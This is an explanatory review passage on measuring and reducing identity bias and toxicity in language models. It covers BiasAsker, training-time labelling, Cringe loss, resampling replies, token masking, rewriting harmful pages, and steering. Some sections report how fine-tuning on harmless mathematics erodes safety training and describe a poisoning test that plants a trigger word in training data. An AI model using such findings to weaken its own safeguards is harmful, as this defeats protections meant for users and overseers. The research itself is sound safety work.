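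*BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests what a chatbot will say about groups. The researchers collected 841 groups and 8,110 properties, such as being poor or violent, and wrote opposites for the negative properties because many chatbots refuse to answer openly insulting questions. A program combines these into questions, some of which ask the chatbot to compare two groups, such as "Who do you think is smart, Group A or Group B?" If the chatbot picks one, the researchers call this absolute bias.

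Other questions ask about one group at a time, and the program counts how often the chatbot gives a favourable answer. If p with subscript g is that share for group g, and there are k groups with an average share of p̄, the relative bias is the variance

$$B = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\left(p_g - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

If a chatbot answers favourably 50% of the time about men and 30% of the time about women, the average is 40% and the variance is 0.01. Wan and colleagues multiply the variance by 100, so this chatbot would score 1.

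| Chatbot | Comparisons in which it favoured a group | Average relative bias | Relative bias on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 22.71% | 6.97 | 13.60 |
| BlenderBot | 18.41% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | 2.72% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

If there were only two groups, DialoGPT's average score of 6.97 would mean a gap of about 53 percentage points between them, and BlenderBot's 0.92 would mean a gap of about 19. On gender, DialoGPT favoured men. DialoGPT still treated groups very differently even though its developers had filtered out offensive words, but the test can't show whether the filter made this better or worse without an unfiltered version for comparison. The ChatGPT figures are from an early version and a much smaller set of questions, which the researchers had to type in by hand.

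A chatbot can easily pass both tests with useless replies. One that says yes to every question about a single group has no relative bias, and neither does one that always changes the subject. Developers therefore also need to check that the replies are sensible.

A developer could measure a filter's effect by giving the same sentences to the filtered model and its unfiltered baseline. Suppose the baseline changes the subject for 5% of users who say they are Muslim and 3% of those who say they are left-handed, while the filtered model does so for 12% and 4%. Filtering has then made the chatbot more evasive by 7 percentage points with Muslim users but only 1 point with left-handed users, so the increase is 6 points larger for Muslim users. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues made this comparison, because they tested finished chatbots without an unfiltered baseline.

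## Ways to use flagged text instead of deleting it

Deleting an attack on a group also removes an example from which the model could have learned to recognise such attacks. Researchers have therefore tried labelling flagged text, training models to avoid it, replacing or hiding parts of it, rewriting it, and even adding more of it. Most of these experiments measured toxicity or safety in general, so their headline figures are weaker evidence about attacks on identity groups than they appear to be.

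### Labelling the text

The simplest alternative is to keep all the text, label it as safe or unsafe during training, and ask the model for safe text when it is in use. Xu, Ju and colleagues tried this with a small Reddit model in 2020, and it reduced flagged replies about as much as deletion did.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea to general pretraining. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences, scored each sentence with the Detoxify classifier, and put a marker in front of it that meant either "good" or "bad". A model with 124 million parameters then learned to predict the markers and the sentences together, by maximising

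$$\sum_{i} \log p(c_i, x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1})$$

where x with subscript i is the i-th sentence of a document and c with subscript i is its marker. To get harmless text, the researchers started the output with the "good" marker. The model had learned what toxic sentences look like, but also that they seldom follow that marker.

Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and filtering produced the second-largest reduction. To train the filtered model, the researchers removed the documents with the worst average toxicity scores and repeated the rest until it had trained on as many tokens as the other models. The labelled model did slightly better than the ordinary one on LAMBADA, which tests the use of earlier context, while the filtered model did worse. However, the labelled model's output was somewhat less varied.

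Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the output, so it missed the same stereotypes in both. This makes every method in the comparison look more effective than it is.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), Nvidia researchers wrote the labels in plain English. They cut their corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. Most passages that scored at least 0.5 got an instruction such as "This is a toxic post", and most that scored below 0.1 got one such as "This is a non-toxic post". About 65% of the corpus had no label. A second version used numbers, such as "toxicity: 0.1".

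They compared both versions with two kinds of filtering. One replaced the toxic passages with harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same. The other deleted whole documents without replacing them. The table shows changes relative to an untreated model. The first three rows are averages over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the last row comes from a single small model.

| Treatment of toxic text | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | Recognition of offensive text (AUC) |
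|---|---|---|
| Labels as instructions | −61% | +1.3% |
| Labels as numbers | −54% | +1.4% |
| Passages replaced with harmless ones | −17% | +2.5% |
| Documents deleted | −4.6% | −8% |

Labelling reduced toxicity far more than either filter, and the gap was similar in a model with 8.3 billion parameters. But most of the benefit came from putting the non-toxic label in front of the prompt. Without it, models trained on labelled text were only slightly less toxic than the untreated ones. A chatbot built this way therefore needs the non-toxic label in every conversation. The developer also has to control who can set the label, because the model has learned to associate the toxic label with toxic text.

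The filter that replaced toxic passages did not harm recognition, although other researchers have measured such losses. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model trained on as much text as the others. Another possible reason is that their filter removed only about 4% of the passages.

Labelling keeps flagged text in the training data, but it also keeps the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective scores a gay man's description of his life as toxic, the model still trains on it but learns to avoid similar text when asked for a non-toxic answer. This could make a chatbot evasive with gay users, though neither study tested for it.

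### Training against unsafe replies

A model trained on labeled unsafe text still learns to produce it under some condition. A developer can instead train the model to make such text less likely. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, did this with conversations from BlenderBot 3, which Meta had put online in August 2022. Users could mark the chatbot's replies as good or bad. Crowdworkers later rated a sample and judged 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's.

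The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to sort the chatbot's replies into good and bad. The model learned from good replies in the usual way. For bad ones it used the Cringe loss, which works token by token. At each token of a bad reply, the method picks an alternative from the tokens that the model currently finds most likely. It then compares the model's scores for the two, where a higher score means a higher probability:

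$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{alt}}}}{e^{s_{\text{alt}}} + e^{s_{\text{bad}}}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the bad token and the alternative have equal scores, and 0.13 when the bad token's score is 2 lower. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the bad token's score below the alternative's.

In a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, training against the bad replies added little to deleting them. Training only on the good replies raised the share of responses that the rating classifier approved from 83.3% to 90.3%, and training against the bad ones as well raised it to 90.4%. The gain in word-overlap F1 was clearer, from 0.166 to 0.175, but F1 is a weak measure of quality.

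Both figures cover more than safety, because the "bad" replies included nonsense and changes of subject. To test safety specifically, the researchers took the model trained on good and bad replies and added different kinds of training. They then used a safety classifier to check its responses in ordinary conversations and in the most hostile ones.

| Model | Approved replies | F1 | Safe, ordinary conversations | Safe, most hostile conversations |
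|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 0.165 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 0.175 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Plus Cringe loss on unsafe replies | 71.3% | 0.123 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Plus one stock message | 39.7% | 0.138 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied stock messages | 87.7% | 0.156 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied messages, with Cringe loss on using them needlessly | 90.4% | 0.172 | 100% | 99.6% |

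Applying the Cringe loss to unsafe replies barely improved safety and often made the model incoherent. Xu and colleagues think this is because the loss penalises bad answers without supplying good ones. The stock messages, a variant of the 2020 non-sequiturs, did supply an answer, but the model then used a single message far too often. The Cringe loss was most useful for correcting this overuse, when the researchers applied it to stock messages in safe conversations, where the model had no reason to change the subject.

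The varied messages mention something from the user's last turn, as in "Talking about [subject] in this context seems to be a sensitive subject." If the classifier wrongly flags a conversation about being Muslim, the chatbot could learn to say that Islam is a sensitive subject, and that reply would count as a success in an average safety score.

The researchers trained the final version of the full 175-billion-parameter model on both good and bad replies. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but this test used only safe conversations, so it gives little evidence of how the model responds to a bigoted user.

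### Replacing a reply with a more common one

Writing good replies to hostile remarks is expensive. In *Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus* (2025), Liang, Wang and colleagues present ISAAC, a method that tries to find such replies in the corpus instead. They assume that most replies to any kind of context are safe and that unsafe ones are few and unusual. If they are right, replacing each reply with a common one from a similar conversation should make the corpus safer without anyone labelling it.

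The program first finds conversations whose contexts resemble the one at hand. It then groups their replies by meaning and picks a reply, with a strong preference for large groups. If d with subscript k is the share of replies in group k, the probability of choosing that group is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{d_k/(s\tau)}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/(s\tau)}}, \qquad s = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{d_1 - d_{\text{last}}}$$

where the groups run from largest to smallest and τ is a constant that the developer sets. The factor s makes the preference stronger when the two largest groups are close in size. The model then trains on several replies chosen this way for each context.

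Suppose three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the replies, and τ is 0.1. Then s is 0.67, and the probabilities of choosing the groups are about 94%, 5% and 1%. The share of attacks falls from 20% to 1% if they make up the smallest group, but rises from 50% to 94% if they make up the largest.

That second case is a serious risk when a comment attacks an identity group. Baheti and colleagues found that Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about 42% of the time. If the other replies split into objections, jokes and changes of subject, agreement could easily be the most common response, and the method would then replace objections with endorsements.

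Liang and colleagues tested the assumption by varying the proportion of unsafe replies in the training data. A small model trained with the method then rewrote unsafe replies from a test set. It made 78% of them safe when 4% of the training replies were unsafe, 62% when 10% were, and 44% when 30% were. Choosing replacements at random made 52% safe. Even in the best version, the rewritten replies were much less varied than the originals.

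The method did worse in a test with chatbots that handle bookings. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, which describes an earlier version of the method, that they created the "unsafe text" for this test by inserting the word "wedge" into ordinary replies. They then counted how often the chatbots repeated it. With unsafe text in 10% of the training data, the share of dialogues in which the chatbot SOLOIST produced the word rose from 13.5% to 26.8%. Always choosing the largest group reduced it to 2.5%. The test shows how the sampling can go wrong, but not how often it would with real attacks.

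A safety classifier can remove known unsafe replies before the sampling starts. In the 2025 study, this produced fewer safe BlenderBot replies than a stock message did (59.9% compared with 63.7%, using the same classifier), but the replies were more varied. The researchers also report that the replies were more engaging, but they measured this with a classifier that detects positive sentiment rather than by asking people. A cheerful reply to a racist remark would score well on this measure. The researchers did not compare the method with deleting the flagged replies.

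### Hiding single words

Deleting a whole page because of one sentence wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead scored every token and kept the page. They tried two versions. Removal replaces each flagged token with a blank marker. Masking leaves the token in place as context but gives the model no reward for predicting it. In both, the model maximises

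$$\sum_{t} m_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where m with subscript t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other.

In ordinary pretraining, masking would suit an article that quotes an attack on a minority to rebut it. The attack stays in the model's context while it learns the rebuttal, but the model doesn't learn to produce the attack. A dialogue model gets the same protection when the developer trains it only on the response.

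However, Rathi and Radford tested the method on medical knowledge, not toxicity. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding tokens did less damage to biology than deleting documents. The effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about a 7,000th of the computing power to match the token-removal model on medical text, compared with about a 30th to match the document-deletion model. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse on subjects unrelated to biology.

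These results may not carry over to attacks on groups. Medical knowledge comes with medical words, so hiding "catheter" and the words around it targets that knowledge specifically. But the sentence "Women exaggerate problems they have at work" consists entirely of words that a model needs for other purposes. A token filter could hide the whole sentence, but it would first have to recognise the attack, which current classifiers do badly. Rathi and Radford also point out that a model trained on data filtered for toxicity will still have seen the "toxic" words in harmless contexts. Hiding tokens is therefore more promising for slurs and quotations than for stereotypes.

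### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also keep the information on a flagged page by having a language model rewrite it. *Safety Pretraining* scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and used Llama 3.1 to rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational style. It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. It also scattered a warning marker through the remaining unsafe text so that the model being trained could learn to predict when text was about to become harmful. During use, the program discards the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

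One of the researchers' examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connected to racism. The published excerpt no longer mentions Duluth or 1920. The original page didn't attack anyone, and rewriting it replaced a specific historical record with a vaguer one.

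To measure the effects, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them all the same safety training, and then trained them on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
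| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers and guided generation as well | 8.4% |

Deletion alone made the model slightly less safe. The researchers think this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, and it fits the concern about chatbots trained without examples of people responding to bigotry. But the filter was extreme and removed every page with even a slight risk, so the smaller and less varied corpus may also have contributed.

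The full method had little effect on scores in general knowledge and reasoning tests. The evidence on needless refusals is less clear. The study's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Most importantly for identity groups, the harmful requests ranged from hacking to fraud, so a model could get much better at refusing to write malware and still agree with the claim that women exaggerate their problems.

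### Keeping toxic text and suppressing it later

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues that toxic text should be kept in the training data rather than filtered out, because a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more clearly, which makes it easier to suppress afterwards.

A language model represents concepts roughly as directions in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap of concept i by its largest similarity to any other concept:

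$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means no overlap, and a value of 1 means that two concepts lie on the same line. If toxicity overlaps with, say, arguing, then pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at arguing. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap for a rare pattern shrank as the researchers added more examples of it.

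They then trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and posts from the hostile forum 4chan, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text the same. To suppress toxicity, they used a method they call steering: they found the 30 parts of the network that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activity of those parts away from toxicity while the model was writing.

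The table compares the models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts, which concern 13 identity groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
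| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. With every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained without it. The lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a loss of 3.23, which means nearly twice the original perplexity, so medium steering is a fairer example. It reduced toxicity to 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the model trained without 4chan text still scored 19.8 at a similar loss.

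Weak steering also did better than the labels of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which the researchers tested on a similar model. Labels written as instructions brought toxicity to 19.0 at a loss of 2.73, while weak steering brought it to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. The best proportion may well differ for a larger model or another forum.

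The experiment also doesn't quite test filtering, because C4's creators had already removed pages using a word list, and the researchers added posts from one notorious forum instead of restoring what a filter would normally delete. They also didn't test conversations, and a model that continues a ToxiGen prompt harmlessly may still agree with a user's stereotype.

### Whether pretraining filters matter after safety training

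Developers now give nearly all chat models safety training after pretraining. If this training removes most toxic behaviour, a pretraining filter may not be worth the harmless text it deletes.

Some of the evidence supports this view. In *Safety Pretraining*, immediately after safety training, all the models rarely fulfilled harmful requests, including the one pretrained on unfiltered web text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, preference training worked better on the model whose pretraining data included 4chan, reducing its toxicity from 49.5 to 27.5, compared with 41.4 to 38.9 for the model pretrained without it. In 2026, Cheruvu and colleagues made two of their three chatbots less toxic than clean fine-tuning did by supplying good replies to hostile contexts.

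Deleting documents can also interfere with later training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Hiding medical tokens instead avoided this problem. The resulting model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals.

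The opposing argument is that safety training may suppress a behaviour without removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, a round of harmless mathematics training raised the share of harmful requests that the unfiltered model fulfilled nearly fourfold, to 38.8%, while the model with the full set of pretraining measures changed little. (The researchers call the earlier rate "near-zero", but these figures imply about 10%.) Introducing the warning markers only during fine-tuning gave a final rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% when the markers were used from the start. Korbak and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that using labels throughout pretraining reduced toxicity much more than using them in only the last tenth or half of it.

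Rathi and Radford provide similar evidence for filtering itself. They measured how much further training on medical text it took to restore their largest models' medical ability. Models filtered by token removal needed 13 times as much text as models treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining, and models filtered by document deletion needed 1.5 times as much. A toxicity filter would probably be easier to undo, because a model has to learn many facts to become good at medicine but hardly any new ones to insult a group in a language it can already write.

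The evidence for intervening during pretraining is therefore stronger than the evidence for deletion. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model that stayed safest after the mathematics training had been trained on rewritten pages, refusals and explanations. The model trained only on the safest pages fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests after that training, more than the unfiltered model. These were small models, and the harmful requests were not specifically about identity groups. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare how large chat models pretrained with and without a toxicity filter answer attacks on particular groups after the same safety training and further fine-tuning.

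Durability matters more when outsiders can retrain the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning and repair what has changed. A developer who releases the weights can't do this for the versions other people make, and even someone who only wants a better mathematics tutor may weaken the model's safety training without noticing.
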